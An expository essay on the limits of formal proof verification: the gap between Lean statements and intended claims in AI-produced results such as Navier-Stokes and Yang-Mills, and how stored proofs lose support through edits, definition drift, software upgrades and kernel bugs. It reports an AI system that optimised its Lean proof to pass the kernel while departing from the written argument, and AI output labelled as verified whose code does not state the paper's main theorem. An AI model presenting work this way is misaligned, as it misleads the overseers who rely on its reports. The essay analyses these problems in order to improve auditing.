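Paulson gives the example of a refereed paper that assumed every number is nonzero. Zero is a number, so the assumption is false, and anything follows from it. A correct kernel will accept "if every number is nonzero, then P" for any P, and the theorem will be true but never apply to anything. The author presumably meant that some particular number was nonzero. An auditor can catch this kind of mistake by asking for one example that satisfies all the assumptions.

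The order of two phrases can also change what a theorem means. The Kepler conjecture, which Thomas Hales proved, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales's team later produced a formal proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe a detail that Nadja Scharf pointed out in 2017. Hales bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, and the constant c may depend on the packing. The intended statement has one constant for all packings. Written out, the two statements are:

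- For every packing there is a constant c such that the bound holds for every r.
- There is a constant c such that the bound holds for every packing and every r.

If a single c, say 5, works for every packing, then every packing is within 0.01 of the limit once r reaches 500. If each packing has its own c, there may be no radius large enough for all of them. The difference doesn't affect the traditional conjecture, which concerns the density of a whole infinite packing, because c/r shrinks to zero for each packing as r grows. But the weaker statement gives no guarantee for a container of a known size.

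Readers can also misread a correct statement because of how the software displays it. In Lean, division of whole numbers rounds down, so "1 / 2 = 0" is true for whole numbers but false for fractions, and readers have to guess which is meant if the display doesn't show it. Freek Wiedijk called a related fault "Pollack-inconsistency", after Pollack's question about what a checked file proves. Roughly, a proof assistant has this fault if it can print a formula that it would read back as a different one. Wiedijk found it in several well-known proof assistants and thought a small change to their printing code would fix it.

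### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer gave a general reason why no proof can rule out mistakes like these. His target was program verification, and his argument was roughly this:

1. A derivation shows that one formal statement follows from others.
2. Whether a formal statement correctly describes a physical machine is not a relation between formal statements, because a machine is not a statement.
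3. So no derivation can establish that the description is correct.

The developers of Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, could prove facts about their formal description of the processor, but they would have to test a real chip to learn whether it behaves as described.

Kallel and El Louadi consider a mathematical question instead of a machine. Suppose someone wants to check mechanically that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. The check can only compare formal objects, so it needs a formal version of Q, called S′. A proof that S and S′ agree doesn't show that S′ expresses Q. Adding more formal versions doesn't help, so someone eventually has to judge, without a proof, whether a formal statement expresses the intended question.

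This argument seems right, but it shows only that the comparison can't be a formal proof. Kallel and El Louadi go too far when they say that nobody can mechanize the comparison even in principle. A language model, like a person, can read an English sentence and a Lean statement and point out differences between them without deriving anything. People make the final judgement because the intention is theirs. If the engineer and a language model disagree about whether the guard matters, the people responsible for the building decide what the requirement was.

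Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a different argument that faithful translation is hard. They argue that a translator has to resolve ambiguities in the original text, and that doing so is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops, which no program can do in every case. For instance, the phrase "let k be the number of steps before this program stops" refers to a number only if the program does stop. Other ambiguities are even harder to resolve, and there is no limit to how hard they can be. But the result concerns a translator that has to handle every possible text correctly, a standard human translators would also fail. It doesn't imply that any particular sentence is hard to translate.

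### Tests of a formal statement

People who write formal statements can find mistakes in them, though this does not refute Fetzer. One way is to work out what should follow if the statement is right. Suppose a colleague asks the engineer to enter a typical morning at the building, with the door locked, the alarm on and the guard present, and to confirm that it meets the fourth requirement. The engineer would find nowhere to enter the guard. It matters that a colleague chooses the example, because an engineer who forgot the guard when writing the requirement may well forget the guard again when testing it.

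Checking a formal statement by proving its expected consequences works better for definitions than for finished theorems. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem S, anyone can prove "if S, then C" for any C that has its own proof, even if C is unrelated to S, so passing the test is no evidence that S is the intended statement. A wrong definition is less likely to pass by accident. If a file defines a property of groups, an auditor can try to prove that a group known to have the property satisfies the definition and that a group known to lack it doesn't.

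Another test is to have two people formalize the same claim separately and compare the results. The kernel can check a proof that their definitions always agree, and if they can't find such a proof, the attempt will often show where the definitions differ. They should compare definitions rather than whole theorems, since any two proved theorems trivially imply each other. Like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the two people may make the same mistake. If the building's manual never mentions the guard, both will probably leave it out.

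Definitions from a shared library need much less checking, because other people's proofs have already tested them. But someone can still put two quantifiers in the wrong order when stating a theorem, and readers still have to know the library's conventions. In Lean's library, 1/0 equals 0, which saves users from repeatedly proving that a denominator isn't zero. A theorem about 1/x may therefore include x = 0, a case the reader would have assumed it left out.

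These tests have found mistakes, and none of them requires a formal version of anyone's intention. Each one compares the statement with a consequence, another formalization or earlier use, and a person then decides whether the comparison is good enough. The tests make Fetzer's argument much less worrying for a statement that people have tested, though they don't refute it.

### The unit-distance conjecture and the ten results of August

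In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians expected the number to grow only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements with many more such pairs. As Kallel and El Louadi recount, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted a shorter version of the argument the same day, having rewritten and verified it themselves. They traced its main ideas to earlier work, and Gowers said he would recommend the result for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal.

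On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi praise the release for its care. The proofs have no gaps and use only Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI also put the statements in separate files and set up Comparator to check the proofs with two kernels. The proofs are about 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, so checking whether the statements are the intended ones requires reading only about a quarter of one percent of the Lean code.

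But that quarter of one percent is difficult, because the statement files define 218 terms of their own to support 38 theorem statements. The statement about spherical codes, which are arrangements of points on a sphere, needs 60 definitions, while those about Ramsey theory and non-sofic groups need three each. The statement about the closest vector problem, which matters to some newer kinds of cryptography, has 40, including its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. A theorem that a problem is "NP-hard" means what readers expect only if those definitions are right.

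OpenAI's metadata lists the whole release's review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert checked the statements, though they concede in their limitations section that the label doesn't prove nobody read them. They also admit that file size is a crude measure of reading effort and that counting definitions ignores how hard each one is. They don't say how many of the 218 terms already had a usable definition in Mathlib, and any term without one needs a new definition.

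They attribute the different outcomes in May and August to the supply of expert readers. If a claim costs g dollars to generate and takes a hours to audit, a budget of B dollars pays for B/g claims, and experts with H hours can audit H/a of them. OpenAI put the cost of each August problem below $2,000, so a million dollars would buy at least 500 claims. If each takes three working days to audit and the specialists in a field can spare a total of 240 hours, they can audit ten. Cheaper proofs increase the number of claims a budget can buy without increasing the number that experts can audit.

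This economic argument is persuasive, but two cases from one company are a weak test of it, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge. The unit-distance problem is also unusually easy to state and understand, so the five mathematicians could concentrate on the proof. We don't know how quickly they would have dealt with a claim that needed dozens of technical definitions.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

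One of the ten results is a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes. He proposed that an algebra built from an infinite group determines the group, provided the group has property (T) and satisfies the infinite conjugacy class condition. A counterexample consists of two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

Within a day, someone posted a critique claiming that OpenAI's groups don't satisfy the infinite conjugacy class condition. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rejected it. Other readers found an apparent error in the critique and noticed that its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Two other laboratories produced AI-generated counterexamples, and some people asked language models who was right. The dispute was still unresolved on 28 August, when Kallel and El Louadi archived the files.

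Kallel and El Louadi treat this as a fidelity problem of the kind that is hardest to audit. They suggest that the lemmas used to establish the condition may not apply to the groups OpenAI constructed. But they also report that the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, a valid proof of the statement includes a proof that the groups satisfy the condition, and a sound kernel would have rejected any use of a lemma where it didn't apply. The critique can then be right only if the kernels made a mistake. Lean's developers fixed three soundness bugs on 21 August, so it would be sensible to check the proof with the repaired kernels, which takes no knowledge of Connes's conjecture.

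The other definitions leave more room for doubt. Property (T) is a condition on all the ways a group can act on certain spaces. Lean sorts its objects into levels, and OpenAI's definition considers only spaces at the same level as the group. Considering fewer spaces makes the definition easier to satisfy, so groups that lack property (T) might satisfy it, which would make a counterexample easier to find. The restriction appears harmless for countable groups, because a standard argument shows that fairly small spaces are enough to test the property, and those exist at the lowest level. But an auditor has to know that argument and enough Lean to see why it is needed.

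The statement is 223 lines long and has 22 definitions. Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read it and explained what it means.

### The Navier-Stokes proof and its paper

The Navier-Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The company released a written proof and a Lean version. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), about ten thousand AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17.

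Bastounis and colleagues compared the two versions and found that they contain different arguments. They first show how this can happen with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but the written proof is still wrong, since its factorization gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1.

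One of the differences they found in the Navier-Stokes proof concerns how many derivatives a bound requires. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper bounds a function by means of another function, F, from which it is calculated. Both are sums of waves with a two-part frequency k. The calculation can multiply the strength of a wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives of the result multiplies it by a further |k|^m. If F has s bounded derivatives, its own waves weaken at least as fast as |k|^(−s). The sum therefore has terms of size about

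|k|^(m + 1 − s),

and in two dimensions it is finite if the power is below −2. The paper uses s = m + 4, which gives a power of −3. The Lean proof uses s = m + 5, which gives −4. It therefore needs one more derivative of F and proves a weaker bound. F has derivatives of every order here, so the weaker bound can still be enough for the final theorem. But a mathematician who wants to cite the paper's sharper bound can't rely on the Lean proof for it.

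The other difference Bastounis and colleagues examine is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version involves an extra quantity and proves the bound in a different way. They don't say that either written argument is wrong.

Their explanation is that the AI system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. This procedure doesn't reward the system for following the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system has to abandon it to succeed. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't be enough to show whether it follows the written argument, because somebody would have to check that translation too.

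Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the discrepancy came to light only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI confirmed it. OpenAI told reporters that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. If he is right, the theorem holds, and anyone who needs only the theorem can ignore the written proof. The discrepancy would still be a problem for people who want to learn from the paper or build on its lemmas.

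That person does need to know whether the formal theorem matches the famous problem. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the page that accompanies the Lean code, describes two theorems, one for fluid that fills all of space and one for fluid whose flow repeats periodically in space. Each shows that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force have no smooth solution that lasts forever. These are two of the alternatives in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem description, and the institute offers a million dollars for a solution. But Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people who speak of the Navier-Stokes problem mean the version without an outside force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) calls the use of a force "a controversial loophole".

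A Lean statement can match the official wording exactly and still not capture the question many mathematicians wanted answered. The institute chose that wording in 2000, before anyone used Lean for this purpose. On 11 September, the institute said that the problem "has apparently been settled", and OpenAI has said that it won't claim the prize.

### The 722 manuscripts of October

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, introduced 722 more manuscripts from the same model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, says that around 45% of them, or about 325, came with some Lean code. Other counts are lower. DeMillo and Lipton reported that Lean had verified 162 manuscripts, and a passage from the Xena post, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), mentions 290 theorems with Lean code. OpenAI promised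 to add formalizations as it obtained them, which may explain part of the difference, and the counts may cover different things.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main theorem. According to the quoted passage, the Lean code for around 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, doesn't state the paper's main result. Manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the manuscript's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but different result. Xena points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, an overseer who saw only a column marked "Lean: yes" would probably assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

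OpenAI has retracted three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is some evidence that formalization helps, since a kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

Proofs that an AI system selects from a large number of attempts are also more likely to have faulty statements than the attempts as a whole. Suppose 2% of the formal statements it tries are accidentally too easy, and that it proves 90% of these but only 5% of the faithful ones, which are hard open problems. The share of its successes with a faulty statement is then

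(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05),

or about 27%. If the faithful statements were routine exercises and it proved 90% of those too, the share would stay at 2%. So the harder the problem, the more closely somebody should read the statement of a claimed solution.

To make this calculation for real results, people need to know how many problems the system attempted. Kallel and El Louadi complained that OpenAI had left this out in August. In October the company published statistics on attempted problems, along with estimates of computing costs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It said it had drawn on advice and public recommendations from an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It also set up procedures for revising and citing the manuscripts, and was looking for a community-run host that would meet the group's guidelines.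 These steps help readers judge the collection as a whole, but not whether a particular Lean statement is the right one. The announcement doesn't mention any human review of the statements.

### A committee that read the statement

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang-Mills theory exists. Physicists use Yang-Mills theories to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and one of the Clay Institute's prize problems requires a rigorous construction of one. Five physicists examined the material before its release. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and statements matched the standard ones, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

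Douglas and colleagues explained on 25 November that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang-Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. This is good evidence that tests of expected consequences work, and that they work best when someone other than the producer chooses them. The Lean code runs to about a million lines, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, and the written proof to 1,147 pages, which the committee did not claim to understand fully. Its members could still find the weakness because they were checking the theorem's statement, not its proof.

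Their approval didn't end the argument. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, objects that OpenAI has proved only weak existence. Roughly, this means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without establishing what the limit is like. The official problem description, by Edward Witten and Arthur Jaffe, who is a member of the committee, accepts such a result only if the proof also establishes certain properties of the limit, which the post says OpenAI has not done. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, complains that the committee's assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims.

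Both sides may be right about what they examined. The committee tested whether the constructed theory is Yang-Mills theory, while the objection is about how much of the prize problem the construction solves. The answer to the objection depends on a sentence in the official description, which was originally written in English, so more checking of the Lean proof wouldn't settle it.

### How to audit a statement

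Kallel and El Louadi turn the known kinds of mismatch into a list that an auditor can work through. The table gives the main entries, without the one based on the Connes critique:

| Possible mismatch | What the auditor should find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order of quantifiers | whether one constant works for every case or each case has its own | Kepler theorem |
| Substitute statement | whether anyone has shown that the usual claim follows from the formal one | Kepler theorem, stated for finite containers |
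| Local definition | whether it agrees with the standard definition | 218 terms in the August release |
| Restricted range | whether the statement leaves out cases that the original claim covers | property (T) |
| Local model of computation | whether its machines and complexity classes are the usual ones | closest vector problem |

The list has no entry for contradictory assumptions, like the one in the paper Paulson described. An auditor should probably look for these first, since they make the rest of the statement irrelevant. Kallel and El Louadi haven't yet tried the list on a large collection of proofs, so nobody knows how many mistakes it would catch.

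They also propose that journals name the person who audited a statement and, where possible, pay them. A result could carry one of four labels: checked by a kernel; checked, with the statement set apart for auditors; audited by a named expert; or audited, with a published argument that the formal and informal claims match. They put the August results at the second level and the unit-distance result, in effect, at the fourth. These labels would be more informative than "verified in Lean", which could describe all four. Xena similarly advises readers to run some tests on AI-generated Lean code before trusting it, and notes that in many cases, including OpenAI's October collection, nobody has yet done this systematically.

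Language models can do some of the searching for differences between the certified statement and the intended one. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mismatch in Lemma 8.6, it found the extra derivative and the lines of code responsible in under four minutes. But they had told it where to look, and a model can also report differences that don't exist or don't matter. A person can check a reported difference much faster than they could find it. A report of no differences is harder to evaluate, especially if the same model wrote the statement.

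The manager with the payroll server can't read several million clauses, but the security team can test them. The team can add to the network description a connection that would certainly let an outsider in, then regenerate the clauses and rerun the solver. If the answer is still "unsatisfiable", the clauses don't describe the network properly. If the solver finds the attack, the team can repeat the test with a different kind of connection. Each test can expose only certain mistakes, so somebody who knows the network should choose the tests, preferably not the person who wrote the program that generates the clauses.

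## How a stored result can lose its support over time

A whole number is powerful if every prime that divides it divides it at least twice, like 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 9 (3 × 3). Erdős conjectured in 1976, and Mollin and Walsh independently in 1986, that there are never three powerful numbers in a row. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) uses Lean to prove this for numbers up to 10^14. Lean's kernel checked every step, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The theorem, if true, will still be true in 2031, but by then someone may have changed the files, the software may no longer run, and people may have found new faults in the kernel.

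The proof first rules out runs that start with an even number. If n is even, either n or n + 2 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so 2 divides it only once and it isn't powerful. A run of three must therefore begin and end with odd powerful numbers that differ by 2. Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³ with a and b odd, so a computer can list them all up to a given limit. Below 10^14 the list contains seven pairs that differ by 2. The smallest is 25 and 27. The number between them, 26 = 2 × 13, isn't powerful, and neither are the middle numbers of the other six pairs.

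The kernel ran out of memory when making long lists in one go, so Mian and Siddique split the range into 3,204 intervals and wrote a certificate for each, listing the pairs that the interval should contain. The kernel checks a certificate by making the list again. A companion theorem up to 10^12 has another 320 certificates, and checking all 3,524 takes about 46 hours of processor time.

The rest of the proof shows that there is no run of three if every certificate passes. The project's automated build re-checks this part every time someone uploads a change. It skips the certificates, which would need more computing time than the free service allows, and instead inspects stored records of the axioms behind the finished theorems. A successful build confirms the reasoning around the certificates, but the evidence that the certificates pass still comes from the 46 hours of calculation that Mian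 and Siddique ran in 2026.

### A warning from 2014

For some theorems, such as the one that checkers is a draw, checking a proof takes about as much work as finding it. In *Formally verifying "checkers is a draw"*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2014) noted that people expect proofs to be hard to find but easy to check. He thought that users of a large library would not want to repeat such checks whenever they loaded it. Someone could then mark a theorem as proved and later alter it by accident, and the error might go unnoticed for a long time even if the proof assistant worked perfectly.

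Josef Urban (2014) replied in the same thread that the large open libraries attract enough attention that people quite often re-verify them from scratch, sometimes by downloading a package and typing one command. He also expected computers to become so fast that re-checking the largest proofs of the day would soon take very little time. Chow agreed that those proofs would become easy to re-check, but thought people would use faster computers to produce longer ones, and would rather spend the time on new theorems than on re-checking earlier ones. One of his examples was the common remark in papers that a conjecture has been verified for every n up to 26, and Mian and Siddique's theorem is a result of this kind that has a formal proof.

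Urban was right about famous results, and Chow about less famous ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the AI model Claude. It has about 17 million lines, yet dozens of people had recompiled it by the next day, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). By contrast, the automated build still leaves out a check that takes 46 hours of processor time, far less than the 10,000 hours Chow had heard a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture would need. Whether a proof gets rechecked seems to depend at least as much on the attention it receives as on the processor time it needs.

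### Altered data

If somebody accidentally edits one of the 3,204 certificates in 2028, the automated build will still succeed, because it doesn't check them. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character almost certainly gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. So if the overseer computes a certificate's hash in 2031 and it matches the one from 2026, the file is the same for all practical purposes.

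The overseer should get the old hash from somewhere other than the file's own folder, since anyone who can replace the file there can also replace the hash. Blockworks' *Solana says zero-knowledge proofs were root of mid-April bug* describes how the leaders of Solana, a cryptocurrency network, contacted its operators privately about an urgent repair. They posted a hash publicly on X so that the operators could confirm the messages were genuine. This worked only because the operators knew whose accounts had posted the hash.

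A digital signature connects a file to a signer more directly. The signer computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The signature doesn't show when the holder signed it, because the signer can enter any date, or whether the key's owner still controlled the key.

A matching hash shows only that a stored result hasn't changed, and a valid signature shows only whose key signed it. Neither shows that the check was sound, so both can be valid even if a broken script wrote "accepted" without waiting for the checker. Hash functions also get weaker with age. In 2017, when SHA-1 was still widely used, researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Anyone keeping a record for decades should add a newer kind of hash before the old one becomes unsafe.

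If the hashes don't match, an overseer can look for another copy of the file. If the file is a certificate, the overseer can instead have someone check it as it stands and confirm that the statement is still the right one.

### Records that were wrong from the start

Proof assistants save time by checking many proofs at once, so a later proof may use a theorem before the software has finished checking it. Paulson describes a proof that looped forever while other parts of the program, running at the same time, carried on as though it would finish. Using a theorem early is safe if the software eventually waits for every proof and reports any that fail.

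Lammich (2013) found a small example in which Isabelle did not wait for a command to finish. One file contained a command that called itself forever, and another file imported it. The interface loaded the importing file without complaint and displayed the looping file as processed. The command was a test, not a proof, but Isabelle started tests and proofs in the background in the same way. Isabelle developer Makarius Wenzel replied that the software should have exposed the problem by waiting at the right place, and that this step was broken. A script that wrote "accepted" once the files had loaded would have done so for a check that never finished.

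Mian and Siddique had a similar problem. Many of their certificates use a precomputed table, which the kernel has to confirm is correct. During one run, Lean reached its default work limit and stopped before confirming the table, but the script filtered the failure out of its log and reported success. Mian and Siddique found the mistake, corrected the script and described the error in the project's public log.

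A script is less likely to write a false record if it first marks the result "not finished" and changes this only after the checker has returned a final verdict on every part. It also helps to keep the checker's full output, because a filtered log may omit the line needed to spot an error. But these habits can't repair a record that somebody else wrote carelessly years ago. Any hash or signature on it would still verify, and usually only a re-check would reveal the mistake.

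### Definitions that change under the same name

Mian and Siddique copied their definition of "powerful" exactly from Google DeepMind's public collection of formal conjectures and noted which version they had used. The definition counts 0 and 1 as powerful, which is harmless here because 2 isn't powerful, so no run of three can begin at 0 or 1. If the collection's maintainers later change the definition, the copy will stay the same and the theorem will still hold, but someone who looks up "powerful" in the collection may find a different definition from the one the kernel used.

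When a project imports definitions, an update to them can change a theorem's meaning without changing its text. If the proof still compiles, nobody gets a warning. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library in which "IsPrime" means a prime greater than 3. The library can correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumes "IsPrime" has its usual meaning will wrongly believe this of 2 and 3 as well.

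The safety claim changed over time in an Isabelle project about a system of two tanks with an overflow monitor. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) compares 100 definitions and statements from the project's first outline with their later versions. Sixteen had changed in content, and six of those changes concerned safety. In places "less than" had become "less than or equal to", and the main safety requirement now applied only to times from zero onwards. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but Isabelle accepted the files throughout, so its acceptance gave no sign that the safety claim had changed.

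Researchers who test AI systems on collections of formal theorems have the same difficulty. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that a textbook exercise about "perfect sets" in one collection originally had its own definition of the term, and that a later version uses Mathlib's. Another collection exists in at least five widely used versions, and papers often don't specify which one they used.

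One remedy is to tie each human review to the exact meaning the reviewer approved. *ProofPatch* (2026) stores the reviewer's decision with the statement, in the form the kernel checks, and all the definitions it depends on. The decision remains valid as long as the new versions are definitionally equal to the old ones, meaning the kernel can show they are the same by expanding definitions and calculating. A change of notation therefore doesn't invalidate a review, but a change deep in an imported definition does, even if the theorem's text is the same.

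The method can trigger unnecessary reviews, because two definitions may be equivalent in ways that only a nontrivial proof can establish. It also preserves the reviewer's mistakes. If the engineer who forgot the guard had approved the fourth requirement, that approval would stay valid until somebody changed the requirement.

### Software that no longer runs

Mian and Siddique checked their proof with Lean 4.30.0 and the matching version of Mathlib. New versions arrive about once a month, and old proofs often fail to compile with them. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an archive of formal mathematics maintained by AI agents, reports that moving from a late test version of 4.30.0 to one of 4.31.0 broke 44 of 59 projects. Later upgrades broke 100 of 143, 3 of 148 and, most recently, 97 of 191.

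When a stored proof script stops working, that doesn't suggest its theorem is false. Scripts depend on the names of library results and on how particular tactics behave, and both change often. But an overseer whose software can't read a proof can't re-check it. As Tjark Weber reminded other users in a discussion about Isabelle, a script isn't itself a formal proof. It is mostly a set of instructions for the proof assistant, so it is little help without a working copy of that program.

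The simplest remedy is to keep using the old software. As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains, a Lean project contains files that fix the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so that other people can compile it independently. This works only while people can still get those versions and a computer that can run them, and it also keeps the old kernel's faults.

Alternatively, someone can update the proof. The archive's agents do this after each upgrade, and researchers have written repair tools for several proof assistants. Still, *Growing Mathlib* (2025) finds relatively little work on tools and good practice for maintaining large libraries. A repair may also change the statement being proved, and then somebody has to read the statement again. A third option is to store the complete proof in a plain format that other checkers can read, so that nobody has to run the old scripts.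 But the files may be very large, and future programmers need a description of the format.

### The Moonshine formalization

Guu's paper describes these problems in a project that combined two large bodies of Lean code. The theorem is that the Monster, the largest of the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no general family, is the full group of symmetries of an algebraic structure called V♮. The dimensions of V♮ are given by the j-function, a classical function from number theory, minus 744. This explains why 196,884, a coefficient of the j-function, is one more than 196,883, the smallest number of dimensions in which the Monster can act without leaving everything fixed.

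The construction of V♮ was in one code repository, and the Monster was in another that used newer versions of Lean and Mathlib. Guu's team first had to update the older code. The repositories also represented the Griess algebra in different coordinates, so the team proved that the two versions correspond in a way that preserves the operations the theorem needs. Lean checked this proof, but a person still had to judge whether it connected the intended objects.

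Guu sees versioning as a question of trust. When a library publishes a new version, the maintainers of a project that depends on it can upgrade or keep the old one. If they upgrade, they have to repair whatever breaks and work out whether the changed definitions still support their claims. If they keep the old version, they don't receive corrections, and catching up gets harder each year. The Moonshine proof uses a fork of one repository, a separate copy that no longer changes when the original does. Lean accepts the proof with that copy, but that doesn't settle who will maintain the copy.

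Guu concludes that users can't keep auditing everything and will have to rely on maintainers who understand the changes and explain their consequences. That seems right for changed definitions, but Guu goes too far in suggesting that review "can only be trusted". A program can establish that most definitions have not changed, as with the 84 in the tank project, so the maintainers have far fewer to judge. They can also publish their reasons for approving the changes so that other experts can check those reasons.

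### What a record should contain

Someone reading the record in 2031 needs enough information to identify the claim, find the certificate, and recognize any later warning that applies. The table uses Mian and Siddique's theorem as an example.

| Item | Why the overseer needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formal statement | to know what the checker accepted | no run of three powerful numbers up to 10^14 |
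| Definitions | to notice changes of meaning | "powerful", copied from a known version of DeepMind's collection |
| Axioms used | to know what the proof assumes | Lean's three standard axioms |
| Checker and version | to find out whether a bug notice applies | Lean 4.30.0 |
| Library versions | to rebuild the proof | Mathlib 4.30.0 |
| Hash of the certificate | to recognize the same files later | missing from the paper |

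Mian and Siddique's paper links to a public repository but doesn't identify a specific version. They say they have frozen the certified files, and anyone can inspect the repository's history, but a hash in the paper would let readers confirm that the files haven't changed without relying on the repository. Guu's paper gives an identifier for the exact version of each repository.

The list of axioms also helps when someone finds a fault in the compiler. Trail of Bits notes that a proof that relied on a compiled program's answer has an extra axiom in its list. Record maintainers can therefore search for that axiom and leave the other results alone.

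The record should also show how the check was done and which parts of it have finished, because the word "verified" alone can hide the fact that some checks are still running. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland keeps a public log of the checks on Alpöge's proof. On 22 November, the log listed a replay of the complete proof through Lean's standard kernel as still running, although other checkers had already accepted the proof, according to ixbt.com's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

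### After a soundness bug

When developers announce a soundness bug, people who rely on stored results need to know which ones it affects, and they can start with the version number. Each entry in *critical-bugs*, the list of known faults in Rocq (formerly Coq), has fields for the affected versions of Rocq and of its separate checker, coqchk, along with the date of the fix, an example that triggers the fault, and an estimate of the risk. But many fields contain only a question mark. For one fault in the module system, the developers knew that versions 8.3 and 8.4 were affected, but were unsure about 8.2 and earlier, and gave no answer for coqchk. An overseer should treat versions marked with a question mark as possibly affected.

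How the proof was checked also matters, because some of the bugs in Lean's August release notes could not affect a proof exported to a fresh kernel. An overseer with only "Lean 4.32.0" on record can't tell whether those bugs apply.

Software companies also use public vulnerability numbers, which help them find installed programs that need an update. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) gave one of the summer's Lean bugs such a number on 20 August. But updating the program does nothing for the results that the old version has already accepted. Someone has to look for those separately, in roughly this way:

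1. List every result whose record matches the affected versions and way of checking. Include results whose records are too vague to rule out.
2. Mark these results as in doubt, together with every result that depends on them.
3. Replay the certificates in a checker that doesn't have the fault, beginning with those that depend on no other doubtful result.
4. Remove the mark from a result once its own proof and everything it depends on have passed.
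5. Withdraw any result whose proof fails, and tell the people who use it.

Doubt about a result extends to the results that use it, but not to the results it uses. If only one certificate near 5 × 10^13 is in doubt, the theorem up to 10^14 loses its support. The theorem up to 10^12 keeps its support because it has its own 320 certificates, and the general argument that no run of three exists if every certificate passes is also unaffected. A fault in the kernel is more serious because the same kernel checked all of these.

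A failed replay shows that the proof is invalid, but the theorem may still be true. In this case, Donovan Johnson's earlier computer search also supports the theorem. It covered numbers up to 10^22, a hundred million times further, and none of the pairs known from such searches has a powerful number in the middle. Readers have to trust Johnson's program because it was never published, but a fault in Lean gives them no reason to doubt it.

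Mian and Siddique's version of Lean, 4.30.0, probably has at least one of the faults found in August. The Lean Kernel Arena lists official kernels from both before and after it (4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0) as affected by the fault in cached comparisons. This fault casts only slight doubt on their theorem, because it takes a deliberately constructed input to trigger. The choice of checker matters in step 3 because an affected kernel makes the same mistake each time it replays the test's false proof, so repeating the run with that kernel on ten machines would add no assurance.

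A successful replay removes the doubt that came from the announced fault, but it doesn't rule out other faults. Replay isn't possible if only a record survives.

### How risk adds up

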